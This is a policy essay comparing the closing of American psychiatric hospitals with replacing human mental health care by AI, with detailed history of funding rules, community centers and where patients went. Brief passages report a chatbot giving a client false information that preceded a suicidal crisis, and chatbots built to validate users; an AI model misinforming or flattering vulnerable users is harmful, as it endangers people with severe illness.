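# Replacing human care services with AI: lessons from the closing of psychiatric hospitals

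## What the comparison claims

From the 1950s on, governments in many countries emptied and closed large psychiatric hospitals, where people with schizophrenia and other severe disorders often lived for years and sometimes until they died. The policy, known as deinstitutionalization, was to move patients out, admit fewer new ones, and build community services to replace the hospitals. It freed many people from harmful confinement but left others without care, because in some places the hospitals shrank long before anyone had built the community services.

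Artificial intelligence (AI) is now used in mental health care too. Chatbots hold conversations that resemble therapy, and automated systems carry out triage, deciding how urgently a person needs care and what kind. These tools sometimes assist human staff and sometimes replace them. The comparison between the hospital closures and replacing staff with AI rests on the claim that those in charge of a service can close it because a replacement has been promised, and that the replacement can then arrive late, be smaller than promised, or serve different people.

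A replacement can be good at what it does and still come too late, be too small or suit the wrong patients. An excellent clinic that opens ten years after the ward has closed is no use during those ten years, and one for people with mild depression does little for a man with schizophrenia who used to live on the ward. Because the claim concerns timing, size and fit, someone who accepts it can still think the old hospitals deserved to close.

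### What a hospital supplied besides treatment

Replacing a long-stay hospital meant replacing several services at once. Talbott (1979), in *Deinstitutionalization*, an early American assessment of the policy, listed what state hospital patients routinely received: medical and psychiatric care, housing, food, an income or suitable work, social services, and training for jobs and social life. Lamb (1984), in *Deinstitutionalization and the Homeless Mentally Ill*, added supervision by staff, rest for patients' families, a social network, and structure. Lamb also thought the hospitals partly deserved the old name "asylum", because they sheltered patients from pressures that most of them could not cope with.

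A single hospital admission provided all of this, and patients didn't have to file forms to be fed. Outside, each item came from a different agency with its own rules, and a problem with one could cause problems with the others. In *Some Perspectives on Deinstitutionalization*, Lamb and Bachrach (2001) describe people whose illness leaves them too disorganized to report a change of address to the Social Security Administration or to attend a hearing about their benefits. They may then lose their federal income support, and with it a way out of homelessness.

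Talbott's sharpest point was that planners had not provided "any glue to stick the needed services and supports together", so discharged patients had to find and combine them on their own. Talbott remarked that mental health professionals had failed at the same task.

The hospitals did much of this work badly. Lamb and Bachrach write that many patients lived miserable lives there and that the way the hospitals provided sanctuary often led to serious abuses. Talbott's article is angry, but he considered a return to the years before 1955 unthinkable. But patients still had the same needs after they left, and critics who were right about the hospitals' faults had often overlooked how many of those needs the hospitals met. People could make the same mistake with any service whose official purpose covers only part of what its staff do.

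### Release, diversion and alternative services

Lamb and Bachrach divide deinstitutionalization into three parts. Release means discharging people who already live in psychiatric hospitals. Diversion means sending people elsewhere instead of admitting them. The third part is developing alternative services for people who now live outside hospitals, including services for needs they would not have in a hospital.

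In the United States, state hospitals discharged and diverted patients much faster than alternative services developed. The number of people in these hospitals fell from 559,000 in 1955 to about 57,000 in 1998. One reason for the gap is that an administrator can order discharges and turn away admissions, whereas new services need money, trained staff, housing and neighbours who will tolerate them. Talbott observed that the state hospitals had taken a century to reach their full size. Some officials expected closure to lead to the creation of alternatives. In 1968 a New York State commissioner issued a memorandum on the policy, with the rationale that fewer hospital admissions would force localities to develop their own services. Eleven years later Talbott found the state planning another cut in patient numbers, still without the additional community services.

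Because part of it was missing, deinstitutionalization meant something different in practice. Talbott described what states carried out as only discharges and fewer admissions, and called the name a misnomer. *Why deinstitutionalisation still matters* (2026) uses the narrower word "dehospitalisation" for what often happened in the United States.

Closing the hospitals also had a political advantage, because people could support it for opposite reasons. In 1961 Enoch Powell, then Britain's Minister of Health, told hospital authorities that within 15 years they might need no more than half their places for mental illness, which would make at least 75,000 beds redundant. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind* (2025), which quotes the speech, notes that closing the asylums appealed both to a radical left critical of institutional care and to an economic right critical of a large welfare state. Such a coalition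 can agree to close hospitals without agreeing on what should replace them or how much to spend on it.

The policy of closing psychiatric hospitals rested on three untested assumptions, which Lamb and Bachrach set out: that community care would be more humane than hospital care, more therapeutic, and better value for money. Lamb and Bachrach, who had both advocated the policy, later judged that the first two could hold if governments required and paid for comprehensive services for the most disabled patients. Substantial savings generally disappeared once the accounts included the hidden costs of responsible care.

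Where communities carried out all three parts together, Lamb and Bachrach found that most people with mental illness benefited. Many were much more satisfied with their lives than they had been in hospital, and some lived independently or held jobs. *Transition of Mental Health Services from Institutional to Community-Based Care Abroad* (2025), a review written to inform reform in Slovenia, cites a systematic review with similar results, in which most long-stay patients could move out without clinical deterioration. Evidence on the harms is less consistent. Some of the sources it covers connect poor community care with homelessness and imprisonment, while one cohort study found such outcomes only sporadically. The record therefore does not support a general rule against closing institutions, but it does give a reason to examine whether the alternatives were in place.

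Diversion is the hardest of the three parts to observe, because a hospital can in principle follow up the patients it discharges but has no list of the people who never came in. Lamb and Bachrach found that the new generation of patients, who had spent at most brief periods in hospital, was harder to treat than the former long-stay patients and made up a large share of homeless people with severe mental illness. They concluded that a fall in the number of hospital patients could no longer be used to measure success.

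The three parts apply fairly well to AI. Release corresponds to a clinic moving its present clients to a chatbot. Diversion happens when an automated system answers new callers first. They may never reach a person, and there is little record of those who give up at that stage. The alternative service would be the tool together with any human help that supports it.

### Substitution, addition and proof

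A human care service is one in which people do the main work of looking after others, such as therapy, crisis lines, social work and home care. For example, a home carer might come each morning to help an elderly man wash. The contract may mention only washing, but the carer also notices that yesterday's dinner is still on the table. The term describes who does the work, not how well they do it.

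Substitution means using AI in place of a human service that is cut or closed, as when a town dismisses the counsellors on its evening advice line and connects callers to a chatbot. Addition means keeping the human service and using AI as well. For example, a woman might see her therapist every Thursday and use a chatbot on other days to practise what they discussed.

Real cases can fall between the two. In Truthdig's *AI's Threat to Mental Health Care* (2026), Brianna Reinhold, who founded a practice with three therapy centres in Arizona, described its ongoing dispute with Blue Cross Blue Shield, which insures 70% of its caseload. The insurer changed its billing rules and demanded the return of $298,000. Meanwhile, some clients received letters referring them to the insurer's online platform for AI mental health services, with three sessions without a copayment. The centres remain open and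 charge $100 a session, with some free places. This is only Reinhold's side of the dispute. If it is accurate, clients who can pay have gained an option, but the AI service has replaced the therapist for those who can neither pay nor get a free place, even though the centres are still open.

Adding AI to human services also carries risks. Christopher AhnAllen, a psychologist at the Mass General Brigham hospital, told Truthdig about a client who received false information about a workplace from a chatbot, became suicidal and went into hospital. Clinicians eventually learned what the chatbot had told the client, which would have been less likely if the client had been using it without human care.

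Defenders of AI care can answer that in many places AI would not replace anyone, because there are no therapists. A contributor to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* (2025) disputes the premise that "there are no people for these jobs", arguing that the money now going into AI could train mental health professionals and rebuild community spaces. That is an argument about long-term spending, and it offers little to someone on a waiting list now. But the shortage argument supports using AI only where no one is available to provide care, so it gives no reason to dismiss existing staff.

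A proven replacement would justify a closure. A replacement is proven when the new service has been shown to do the old one's job for the people who used it, including the most severely ill. Suppose a health centre wants to close its wound clinic and send nurses to patients' homes. It has a proven replacement once wounds heal as well at home as they did in the clinic, and this is also true for frail patients who live alone.

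The clause about the most severely ill matters because an average can hide harm to them. If a service has 900 clients with mild problems and 100 with severe ones, a new tool that makes the 900 somewhat better and the 100 much worse can still raise the average score. In *Warning*, the American psychiatrist Frances (2025) expects roughly this split from therapy chatbots. Frances rated the chatbot sessions under review as good, and some as brilliant, and thought chatbots useful for most users, who have everyday problems or milder disorders. But Frances considered them dangerous for the minority with psychosis, bipolar disorder, suicidal impulses or eating disorders, partly because their designers build them to validate what users tell them. Frances says the article rests mostly on intuition and experience, so it is better read as a hypothesis to test than as a finding. A replacement can also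 fail people for reasons other than severity. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences report warns that low-income people and ethnic minorities tend to trust digital tools less and use them less, and that forcing them to substitute such tools for human therapy could be particularly harmful.

### Who has drawn the comparison before

Writers began to treat deinstitutionalization as a lesson for other policies while it was still under way. *Deciphering Deinstitutionalization* (1979) compared it with American social programmes from the Kennedy years onward, which commonly began in optimism, moved from demonstration projects to wider funding, and ended in cynicism. Opinion had worsened by 1990, when *Deinstitutionalization* (Mechanic and Rochefort, 1990) reported that a consensus might be forming that the policy was one of the era's most stunning failures. Critics stressed that the services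 that should have accompanied discharge were incomplete.

In *The impact of prison deinstitutionalization on community treatment services*, Frazier, Sung and colleagues (2015) applied Lamb and Bachrach's three parts to the release of prisoners. Using data from the 50 American states for the second half of the 2000s, they tested a "hydraulic" model, in which one institution grows when another shrinks. States whose imprisonment rates fell more tended to see larger rises in admissions for drug and alcohol treatment, though the correlation was weak (−0.24). They found no statistically significant relationship for admissions to state psychiatric hospitals. The study lends some support to the idea that needs reappear elsewhere when an institution shrinks, but it also gives reason not to assume that they move neatly from one particular institution to another.

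*Deinstitutionalization second time around* (Manor and Segal, 2025), an opinion article, makes the closest recent comparison within medicine. It compares the psychiatric closures with the move of acute hospital care into patients' homes with the help of telemedicine. Manor and Segal write that the closures led to unforeseen increases in imprisonment, homelessness, misuse of medication and strain on families. They think home hospital care could bring medical complications, unequal access to technology, costs shifted onto others, and neglect of the most vulnerable patients. They say its success depends on strong infrastructure, fair allocation of resources and careful selection of patients. They accept that psychiatric conditions differ fundamentally from acute medical illness, and they favour the move home if planners prepare for it. The parallel with AI is partial, because home hospital care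 changes where treatment happens but can leave the same professions in charge of it.

Few authors have applied the comparison to AI directly, and those who come close mostly write about the asylum rather than its closing. Jerjes, Harding and colleagues (2025), in *How digital health risks recreating the isolation it aims to solve*, argue that online forms and automated triage in British general practice can shut out people with serious mental illness (a mental disorder, such as schizophrenia, that severely limits daily life) much as asylum walls once did. A person in psychosis may be unable to describe the problem in a text box, or may fear that someone is watching. The paper treats the closing of the asylums as a step forward and does not discuss services that close too early. Oberhaus (2025), in *The Silicon Shrink*, argues that the effort to bring AI into psychiatry has created the conditions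 for making the whole world an asylum. That danger is an institution that spreads too far, whereas the history of the closures points to too little care. Frances foresees human therapists being priced out of most markets but draws no parallel with the hospitals.

The argument about closing a service too soon therefore has a long history in mental health policy and hardly any in writing about AI. It has to rest on the cases themselves, which bear on three questions. The first is whether a closure can be undone if the replacement disappoints. If it cannot, or only slowly, keeping the choice open until more is known has a value, which economists call option value. The second is what institutional capacity is lost when a service closes, including its staff, skills, training posts, buildings, licences and referral links. The third is who will help the people whom the replacement does not reach.

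## The United States: hospitals emptied before community centers were built

The number of patients in American state psychiatric hospitals peaked in 1955. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Returning the Mentally Disabled to the Community* (1977) that the number fell from 559,000 that year to about 504,600 in 1963, the year Congress voted money for community mental health centers. By the middle of 1974 it had fallen by a further 57%, to roughly 216,000.

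*From Residential Care to Supportive Housing for People With Psychiatric Disabilities* (Farkas and Coe, 2019) puts the number of hospital residents in the 1980s at about 130,000. The latest national count, from NRI's *Use of State Psychiatric Hospitals, 2025* (2025), is 36,479 residents in 2023. NRI is the research institute of the state mental health directors' association, and its report is a draft for the states to review.

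| Year | Residents of state psychiatric hospitals | Share of the 1955 peak | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 512,501 | 92% | NRI |
| 1955 | 559,000 | 100% | GAO |
| 1963 | 504,600 | 90% | GAO |
| 1970 | 337,619 | 60% | NRI |
| 1974 | about 216,000 | 39% | GAO |
| 1980s | about 130,000 | 23% | Farkas and Coe |
| 1998 | about 57,000 | 10% | Lamb and Bachrach |
| 2023 | 36,479 | 7% | NRI |

The hospitals lost about 7,000 residents a year between 1955 and 1963, about 24,000 a year between 1963 and 1970, and about 30,000 a year in the early 1970s. Any explanation has to account for why the decline began in 1955 and why it accelerated.

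These figures count patients rather than beds. A 2016 survey of every state by the Treatment Advocacy Center, a nonprofit that campaigns for better access to treatment for severe mental illness, found 37,679 staffed beds in state hospitals, according to AJMC, a managed-care publication. KFF's *Count and Rate per 100,000 of Mental Health Treatment Facility Beds* lists 60,201 inpatient beds for 2024, but that total covers mental health facilities of every kind.

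The long fall in the number of state hospital residents overstates the loss of care for people with schizophrenia and similar disorders. In 1970, according to NRI, 39% of residents had other diagnoses that state hospitals now seldom treat, such as dementia, intellectual disability and addiction. Some care also moved to private psychiatric hospitals and to psychiatric units in general hospitals. *Trend in Psychiatric Inpatient Capacity, United States and Each State* (Lutterman, Shaw and colleagues, 2017) counted patients in inpatient and other round-the-clock treatment across all these settings, and still found 64% fewer in 2014 than in 1970, or 77% fewer relative to the population.

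### Exposure, drugs and the courts

During the Second World War about 2,000 conscientious objectors worked in understaffed mental hospitals instead of serving in the military, and in 1946 *Life* magazine published an exposé of the conditions. The scandal at first brought the hospitals more money, because a foundation set up by some of the objectors persuaded states to raise hospital budgets. Closure became the favoured remedy later. In 1955 Congress ordered a national study of mental illness, and its recommendations informed President Kennedy's 1963 message to Congress. Kennedy cited the deplorable conditions and forecast that a new programme could cut the number of patients by half or more within a decade or two. By 1974 the number had fallen by more than half.

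Chlorpromazine, the first effective antipsychotic drug, came into wide use in the mid-1950s under the name Thorazine. It reduced severe symptoms in many patients, and supporters of the policy expected that people taking such drugs could live at home or in a halfway house, and often work. Chlorpromazine helped people leave, but the number of hospital residents fell by only a tenth in the eight years after 1955, so the drug alone cannot explain the much faster decline later.

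Many discharged patients later returned. Annual admissions rose from 178,000 in 1955 to nearly 415,000 in 1971 while the number of residents fell, so stays were becoming much shorter. GAO reported that by 1972, about 54% of the people entering public mental hospitals had been in one before. Officials at the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the federal agency in charge of the new centers, objected that readmission did not always mean failure, because mental illnesses relapse as physical ones do, but they acknowledged that the high rate suggested that many discharged patients were not getting the services they needed.

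Many of these patients got no community care except medication. GAO traced 36 people in Oregon who were still in touch with a clinic after leaving hospital and found that 25 received only medication. At two clinics in Michigan, staff with large caseloads told the auditors they had little time for therapy. A drug that controls hallucinations makes discharge possible, but patients still need housing and someone to notice when they stop taking it.

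Courts added pressure in the 1970s. Federal judges held that people with mental disabilities had a right to liberty and to treatment in the least restrictive setting that suited their needs. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not simply confine someone who was not dangerous and could live safely outside. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), it required stronger evidence for involuntary commitment. Many states had also tightened their commitment laws. By June 1975, GAO counted more than 100 completed or pending cases on the rights of mentally disabled people, in 39 states and the District of Columbia.

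Such rulings made it harder to admit patients and more expensive to keep them. Judges imposed minimum standards of care, and in 1973 a federal court held that hospitals must pay the minimum wage to patients whose work benefited the institution, so hospitals could no longer count on free labour in their kitchens and laundries. But most of these decisions came after the number of residents had fallen by half, so they sped up a decline that was well under way.

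### How discharge moved costs to Washington

State and local governments had traditionally paid for the public mental hospitals, where care cost about $11,250 per patient per year in 1971. Two federal programmes gave states a financial reason to discharge people, because each covered a person's care or living costs only if that person lived outside these hospitals.

Congress created Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, in 1965. The federal government repays each state at least half of what the state spends on covered care, and more than three-quarters in the poorest states. Medicaid covered care in a mental hospital for patients aged 65 or older and, from 1972, for those under 21, but not for adults in between. It did cover those adults in the psychiatric ward of a general hospital or in an ordinary nursing home. According to KFF Health News, Congress excluded them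 from mental hospital coverage to encourage states to move patients out of large and often substandard institutions.

The second programme was Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which Congress created in 1972 and which began payments in January 1974. It gives a monthly income to poor people who are old, blind or disabled. In the 1975 fiscal year one person could receive at most $146 a month. People in public institutions received nothing, or up to $25 a month if Medicaid was covering their care. Patients therefore became eligible for the full amount by leaving, and from the autumn of 1974 they could apply before discharge.

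Medicaid does not reimburse a state for the care of a 40-year-old man with schizophrenia in a state hospital, but it shares the cost if the hospital discharges him to a nursing home. In one state that GAO used as an example, a month in an intermediate care facility, a basic type of nursing home, cost about $374 in 1975. The federal government paid 68% of this, or $254, and the state paid $120. Based on the national average cost of a hospital place four years earlier, the discharge would have cut the state's own spending on this man by more than four-fifths.

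If the man went to a small group home instead, SSI would give him up to $146 a month, and the state would have to pay for his care. But the Social Security Administration could count the state's contribution to his support as income and reduce his SSI payment. If a public body ran the home, he might get no SSI at all. The group home could then cost the state more than the $120 it would pay for the nursing home. So under the federal rules, a state saved money by emptying its hospitals, and often saved the most by sending the patients to another institution.

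The Medicaid exclusion also applied to some of the services meant to replace the hospitals. The exclusion, which KFF Health News describes as a ban on paying for psychiatric facilities with more than 16 beds, was broader in the mid-1970s. GAO found that federal regulations would treat even a halfway house for mentally ill people as an "institution for mental diseases", which ruled out Medicaid for most residents under 65. Congress had just ordered the community mental health centers to provide halfway houses. Almost half the centers had public sponsors and would have had to hire private operators for their halfway-house residents to receive Supplemental Security Income (SSI). In October 1976 Congress lifted that SSI restriction for small public homes.

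It is hard to tell how much of the decline was due to money, because the drugs, the new laws and the new programmes all overlapped. The timing fits Medicaid well, because the decline sped up after 1965. SSI fits the early decline less well, because payments began only in 1974, when the hospitals had already lost three-fifths of their residents. GAO thought Medicaid had probably affected deinstitutionalization more than any other federal programme.

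Emptying the state mental hospitals did not free up money for new clinics. State spending on the hospitals rose from about $1.7 billion in 1968 to $2.8 billion in 1974, pushed up by inflation, rising admissions and the new standards of care. To build community services, states would have had to fund them and the hospitals at the same time, an arrangement known as double running, and few had the money. In the 1974 fiscal year, Maryland and Michigan each gave only 16% of their mental health budgets to community care.

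### The centers that Congress planned

Kennedy signed the Community Mental Health Act on 31 October 1963. Community mental health centers were to be local clinics where most mentally ill people could get treatment near home, and one of the programme's official aims was to reduce the use of state hospitals. According to GAO's *Need For More Effective Management Of Community Mental Health Centers Program* (1974), NIMH estimated in 1962 that the country needed about 2,300 centers and later lowered the figure to about 1,500. Each center was generally meant to serve an area of 75,000 to 200,000 people.

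Ten years after the Act, 392 centers were open and 148 were in development. By July 1975 the government had awarded $1.2 billion to 603 centers, about 40% of the reduced target. About 500 of those 603 were operating. Only about half of the planned centers ever opened.

The way Congress funded community centers held the program back. The 1963 Act covered part of the cost of buildings but no salaries. A 1965 amendment added grants for staff, which lasted 51 months at first and eight years from 1970. Outside poor areas, the eight-year grants covered up to 75% of staff costs for the first two years, 60% in the third, 45% in the fourth, and 30% for the last four. After that, states and towns were supposed to cover the costs.

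Congress meant the grants as seed money and assumed that other income would replace them. GAO doubted this after visiting 12 centers, because most of their patients were poor and insurance covered little outpatient care. It expected many centers to cut the services that earned least once the grants ended. When GAO reviewed construction funds, it found 32 stalled building projects that tied up more than $23 million, and five finished centers that had opened late or barely opened because they lacked operating money. Some places stayed out of the program for the same reason. Oregon's legislature refused matching funds for two more centers because it could not rely on federal support continuing.

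The five states that GAO studied in 1975 show how loosely the hospital closures depended on the centers.

| State | Hospital patients, 1963 | Hospital patients, 1974 | Fall | Centers with federal grants by mid-1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | 8,100 | 5,000 | 38% | 10 |
| Massachusetts | 17,500 | 6,000 | 66% | 17 |
| Michigan | 20,100 | 6,000 | 70% | 21 |
| Nebraska | 3,700 | 600 | 84% | 7 |
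| Oregon | 4,060 | 1,260 | 69% | 2 |

Oregon cut its number of hospital patients by more than two-thirds with only two centers. In Nebraska, most of the centers opened in 1974 and 1975, after the state had discharged most of its patients. States and counties had also set up clinics without these federal grants, but many were very limited. One Maryland county's clinic offered services four hours a week.

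The centers that did open mostly treated people other than state hospital patients. Public mental hospitals referred only 3.8% of the roughly 780,400 new patients the centers took on in 1974, fewer than any other recorded source except the clergy. A contractor who studied the programme for NIMH concluded in 1973 that the centers had attracted a new kind of patient, who was not very ill and would not have gone to a state hospital. The contractor found that the centers had helped to reduce hospital admissions, but saw no consistent link between the opening of a center and the number of people living in state hospitals. Another contractor asked centers to rank ten goals of the programme, and the 175 that replied ranked reducing the use of state hospitals ninth.

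Congress had given the community centers little reason to make follow-up care for people leaving state hospitals a higher priority. The law required five services: inpatient care, outpatient care, partial hospitalization (treatment for part of each day or night), emergency care, and consultation and education. Congress did not add follow-up care to the list until 1975. The centers also answered to NIMH and local sponsors, while the hospitals answered to the states, so nobody was clearly responsible for a patient who moved from one to the other.

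In early 1975, at GAO's request, the admissions service at Saint Elizabeths, the public mental hospital in Washington, D.C., reviewed the cases of 100 people admitted over one month from three areas that each had a community center. It judged that 90 of them could have been treated elsewhere, mostly at the centers, but the centers had sent 51 of those 90 to the hospital. In Massachusetts, about half the admissions to one state hospital came on evenings and weekends, when the local center was closed.

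In a 1974 report, GAO credited the centers with making mental health services more accessible and varied, and a person with depression was better off being able to see someone close to home. But the centers served largely different people from the hospitals, so they were not a proven replacement. Anyone who judged the programme by how many patients it treated, or how satisfied they were, could have missed that difference.

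In 1981, under President Reagan, Congress replaced the federal grants to individual centers with a block grant to each state for mental health services, which ended the federal plan for a national network of centers. There was a case for giving the states control, since they ran the hospitals and the centers had developed separately. In 1977, GAO had suggested that Congress consider combining the program's funds into a grant to state mental health agencies.

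State mental health spending eventually shifted toward community services, but the shift came late, since the hospitals had lost about three-quarters of their residents by the 1980s. According to NRI, state mental health agencies spent $3.8 billion on hospitals and $2 billion on community services in 1981. By 2023 they spent $14 billion on hospitals and $44.6 billion on community services. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, but the change in proportions is large.

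### Milledgeville

Georgia opened its first state mental hospital in Milledgeville in 1842. Later known as Central State Hospital, it grew into the largest state-run mental hospital in the country and once held more than 13,000 patients. Jack Bernard, the state's first director of health planning, recalls the hospital in *How Georgia ended up with so many homeless people on the streets* (2026), an opinion column in *The Atlanta Journal-Constitution*. The newspaper illustrated the column with a 1940s photograph of visitors looking at a small boy locked in a metal cage.

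Bernard visited every state mental hospital in Georgia and was disgusted by them. In the 1980s Bernard's staff wrote the first state health plan, which recommended closing the institutions because the care was so poor and spending the savings on outpatient care, including boarding houses with professional staff. The two recommendations depended on each other. Bernard presented the plan in person to the lieutenant governor.

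The state carried out the first recommendation over the following decades, partly under pressure from a federal investigation and a legal settlement with the US Department of Justice. It now runs five much smaller hospitals, and the Milledgeville site has only a unit for mentally ill people facing criminal charges. The state did less to carry out the second recommendation. Bernard writes that Georgia politicians of both parties never used the savings to fund outpatient care adequately, and that the state now has the second-fewest mental health providers per person in the country.

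Georgia's commissioner for behavioural health disagrees, and has described extraordinary progress in widening access and improving quality. Bernard is also defending his own plan, so the column is weak evidence of how much money was misdirected. It is better evidence that the state knew what it had to do. Georgia's planners had written that the state should both empty the hospitals and build community centers, but nothing obliged the politicians who emptied the hospitals to pay for the centers.

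### The case against the asylums

One objection is that the hospitals deserved to close, and that regretting how fast they closed amounts to wishing patients had stayed in places like Milledgeville. GAO described public institutions before the 1960s as crowded and generally harsh, with very limited treatment, little privacy and few activities. Many people stayed for years. GAO did not inspect the quality of hospital care, but its description matches Bernard's account of Georgia, where the hospitals were "run more like poorly staffed prisons".

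Many of the patients did not need to be in hospital. A federally sponsored study of 1,800 patients in Texas mental institutions in 1974 concluded that more than 60% could have lived in the community, though only a minority of these could have managed on their own. For patients who could have lived in the community, each extra year in hospital was a serious loss of liberty with little benefit.

Release also helped people when they had somewhere suitable to go. Farkas and Coe cite an international review of people who moved from long-stay hospitals into supportive housing, which combines a permanent home with help that tenants can decline. Their symptoms and social functioning improved or did not get worse, and fewer of them returned to hospital. But this kind of housing became common in the United States only decades after the main wave of discharges, and results are more mixed for people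 who never had a long hospital stay.

In Detroit, GAO auditors visited ten homes under contract to the state's mental health department and found them generally clean and well kept, with residents who took part in activities and used local services. They also visited 13 homes supervised by the social services department. Eight were clean, but several others were filthy, and two were so crowded that the operators had put beds in the living and dining rooms. The auditors did not choose these homes at random, but they noticed across the five states that former patients tended to get more help where the mental health system had kept responsibility for them.

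The French philosopher Michel Foucault made a more radical criticism in the 1960s, arguing that asylums never existed to help anyone but served to control people whom society found troublesome. If that was their only purpose, closing them could harm no patient, and nothing would need to replace them. In *Rethinking Deinstitutionalization*, a psychiatrist who writes online as drstevepsychiatry disputes this view, drawing on the historian Gerald Grob. According to Grob, the founders of the early state hospitals planned for perhaps 100 to 200 patients, and superintendents protested as numbers grew far beyond that. Texas voted in 1889 to build a hospital in San Antonio because, according to the bill, many insane people were already in the state's jails.

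The essay relies partly on superintendents' accounts of their own hospitals and covers the state hospitals only to the end of the nineteenth century, so it cannot be used to excuse the wards of the 1940s. It does show that the hospitals were built to meet an existing need.

The lack of community services also kept people in hospital. In February 1975, 85 of the 114 patients in one unit of a Maryland hospital could have left if they had had housing, day care, transport, work or an income outside. A patient in Massachusetts who was well enough to leave in 1974 stayed another eight months because no halfway house had room. Supporters of rapid closure could argue that waiting for perfect services would have kept people locked up indefinitely, and the slow growth of the centers gives that argument some force.

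## Where the patients and the costs went in the United States

Many of the people who left American state hospitals moved into other institutions, such as jails and nursing homes, and many who fell ill later went to those institutions without ever entering a state hospital. This shift is called transinstitutionalization. *The Last Half-Century of Psychiatric Services as Reflected in Psychiatric Services* (2000), a review of 50 years of articles in that journal, rejects the word "deinstitutionalization" partly because it implies that the places where patients ended up were not institutions.

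Most estimates of where patients went are counts of mentally ill people in nursing homes, shelters or jails at some later date. These counts include people who would not have been in a state hospital even under the old policy, so they can overstate the effect of the closures.

Some patients never left, and about 110,000 people still lived in state hospitals in 1985. Mechanic and Rochefort's *Deinstitutionalization* cites an estimate that nearly a fifth of the patients at any one time had been there for at least 20 years.

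### Nursing homes and boarding homes

States began moving elderly patients to nursing homes soon after Congress created Medicaid in 1965, encouraged by the federal funding rules. *The Paradox of Deinstitutionalization* (Grob, 1995) reports that the number of nursing home residents rose from about 470,000 to nearly 928,000 during the 1960s. By 1985 more than 600,000 residents had a diagnosis of mental illness, more than the state hospitals held at their peak. Care for these residents cost over $10.5 billion.

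The number depends heavily on how one classifies dementia. Mechanic and Rochefort put the share of nursing home residents with a serious psychiatric disorder or dementia between 30% and 75% of about 1.5 million, depending on the definition. Many of these people had come from their own homes or from a short stay in a general hospital. Differences between states are better evidence that patients moved from psychiatric hospitals to nursing homes. Hospital populations fell more in states that used Medicaid more, especially to pay nursing homes.

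Moving to a nursing home made sense for some patients, since state hospitals had kept people with dementia only because they had nowhere else to send them. But Grob writes that many nursing homes provided no psychiatric care, that state officials gave little weight to quality when choosing homes, and that death rates often rose after elderly patients moved. The transfers caused little controversy because old people posed no obvious threat to the neighbours.

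Younger and fitter patients often went to board-and-care homes, halfway houses or supervised apartments. By the late 1980s, perhaps 300,000 to 400,000 people with chronic mental illness lived in such places. Some of these places were effectively small institutions, while others offered the supported life that the reformers had wanted.

### Families and general hospitals

Other patients went home. According to *Transition of Mental Health Services from Institutional to Community-Based Care Abroad*, their relatives have to cope with the symptoms, provide daily care and sometimes decide whether to call the police. If a patient becomes violent, a family member is the most likely victim. In one study the review covers, many relatives who had received no extra support after a discharge wanted the patient to return to an institution.

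Transinstitutionalization tends to be more common in countries where families give less support, which suggests that relatives provide care that institutions would otherwise have to provide. This evidence is international and much of it comes from interviews, so it does not provide a figure for the United States. Unpaid care does not appear in public budgets, and the burden on families is probably the least well measured of all the costs.

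General hospitals took over most short-term psychiatric treatment. By 1987 they were admitting about 1.8 million people a year with a primary psychiatric diagnosis. Between 1965 and 1980, psychiatric inpatient episodes rose sixfold in general hospitals that had no psychiatric unit. Medicaid paid for many of the chronically ill patients, who typically stayed briefly and got little follow-up.

Most of this growth did not come from the state hospitals. Americans were using far more mental health care of every kind. Specialist mental health organizations provided 6.9 million episodes of care in 1983, up from 1.7 million in 1955. Mechanic and Rochefort conclude that most people in the newer services would not have been in the public mental health system in earlier decades.

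People in crisis also go to emergency departments, where some are boarded, meaning they wait a long time because no psychiatric bed is free. *Expert Arguments for Trends of Psychiatric Bed Numbers* (Mundt, Delhey Langerfeldt and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 106 publications from 25 countries that argued for more or fewer beds. Several American publications called for more beds because emergency departments were overcrowded. Two others, one about San Francisco and one about children's emergency care, argued that bed cuts had not harmed care in the system as a whole. The review sorts experts' arguments and does not measure the effect of closing beds, so it is better evidence of how widespread the concern is than of how large the problem is.

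### The Penrose hypothesis

The best-known claim about where patients went concerns prisons and predates the closures. In 1939 Lionel Penrose published a comparison of European countries (14, according to *Advancing Research at the Intersection of Two Systems*). Countries with extensive prisons tended to have small asylum populations, and vice versa. Penrose supposed that a roughly constant share of people needs some kind of institution, so those who cannot get a hospital bed will end up in prison. This became known as the Penrose hypothesis.

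A correlation across countries cannot establish this. Countries differ in wealth, law, policing and family life, and any of these could affect both numbers. A government that prefers punishment to treatment may build prisons and neglect its hospitals without any patients moving from hospital to prison. National totals also do not show whether the extra prisoners would otherwise have been in hospital.

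Following one country over time has a similar weakness. Steadman, Monahan and colleagues (1984) noted in *The Impact of State Mental Hospital Deinstitutionalization on United States Prison Populations* that the number of American state hospital patients fell by 64% between 1968 and 1978, while the number of state prisoners rose by 65%. The correlation between the yearly figures was −0.87, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. But any steadily falling number has a strong negative correlation with any steadily rising one, and crime was also rising.

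Steadman and colleagues traced the individual records of 6,273 men, randomly sampled from those entering state prisons and state mental hospitals in six states in 1968 and 1978. If the closures were filling the prisons, a larger share of new prisoners in 1978 than in 1968 should have previously been in a state mental hospital. Across the six states that share rose from 7.9% to 10.4%, but it rose in only three states and fell slightly in the other three. In Texas the estimated number of new prisoners with a hospital history rose from 18 to 1,004, but even there they could account for only 16.5% of the growth in prison admissions. The researchers found little evidence that former patients had caused the rise in the prison population.

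Steadman and colleagues did find that the share of men entering mental hospitals who had been arrested before rose from 38.2% to 55.6%, although few had ever been in a state prison. They inferred that many had probably spent time in local jails, which hold people for short periods after arrest, and that patients might be moving back and forth between hospitals and jails. Their study did not cover jails, so they could not test this.

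Closures could also indirectly put people in prison who had never been patients. Steadman and colleagues imagined the operator of a run-down hotel who evicts the residents to make room for former patients with government benefits. Some of the evicted residents end up on the street and get arrested.

### Raphael and Stoll's estimate

The most careful estimate of the effect on incarceration comes from Raphael and Stoll (2013), in *Assessing the Contribution of the Deinstitutionalization of the Mentally Ill to Growth*. They used individual US census records, which cover people in institutions as well as in households. They grouped people by state, age, race and sex, such as white men in their early thirties in Ohio, and tested whether incarceration rose more in groups whose hospitalization rate had fallen more. From this they estimated a transfer rate, the number of additional people in prison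 or jail for each one-person drop in the number of psychiatric hospital patients.

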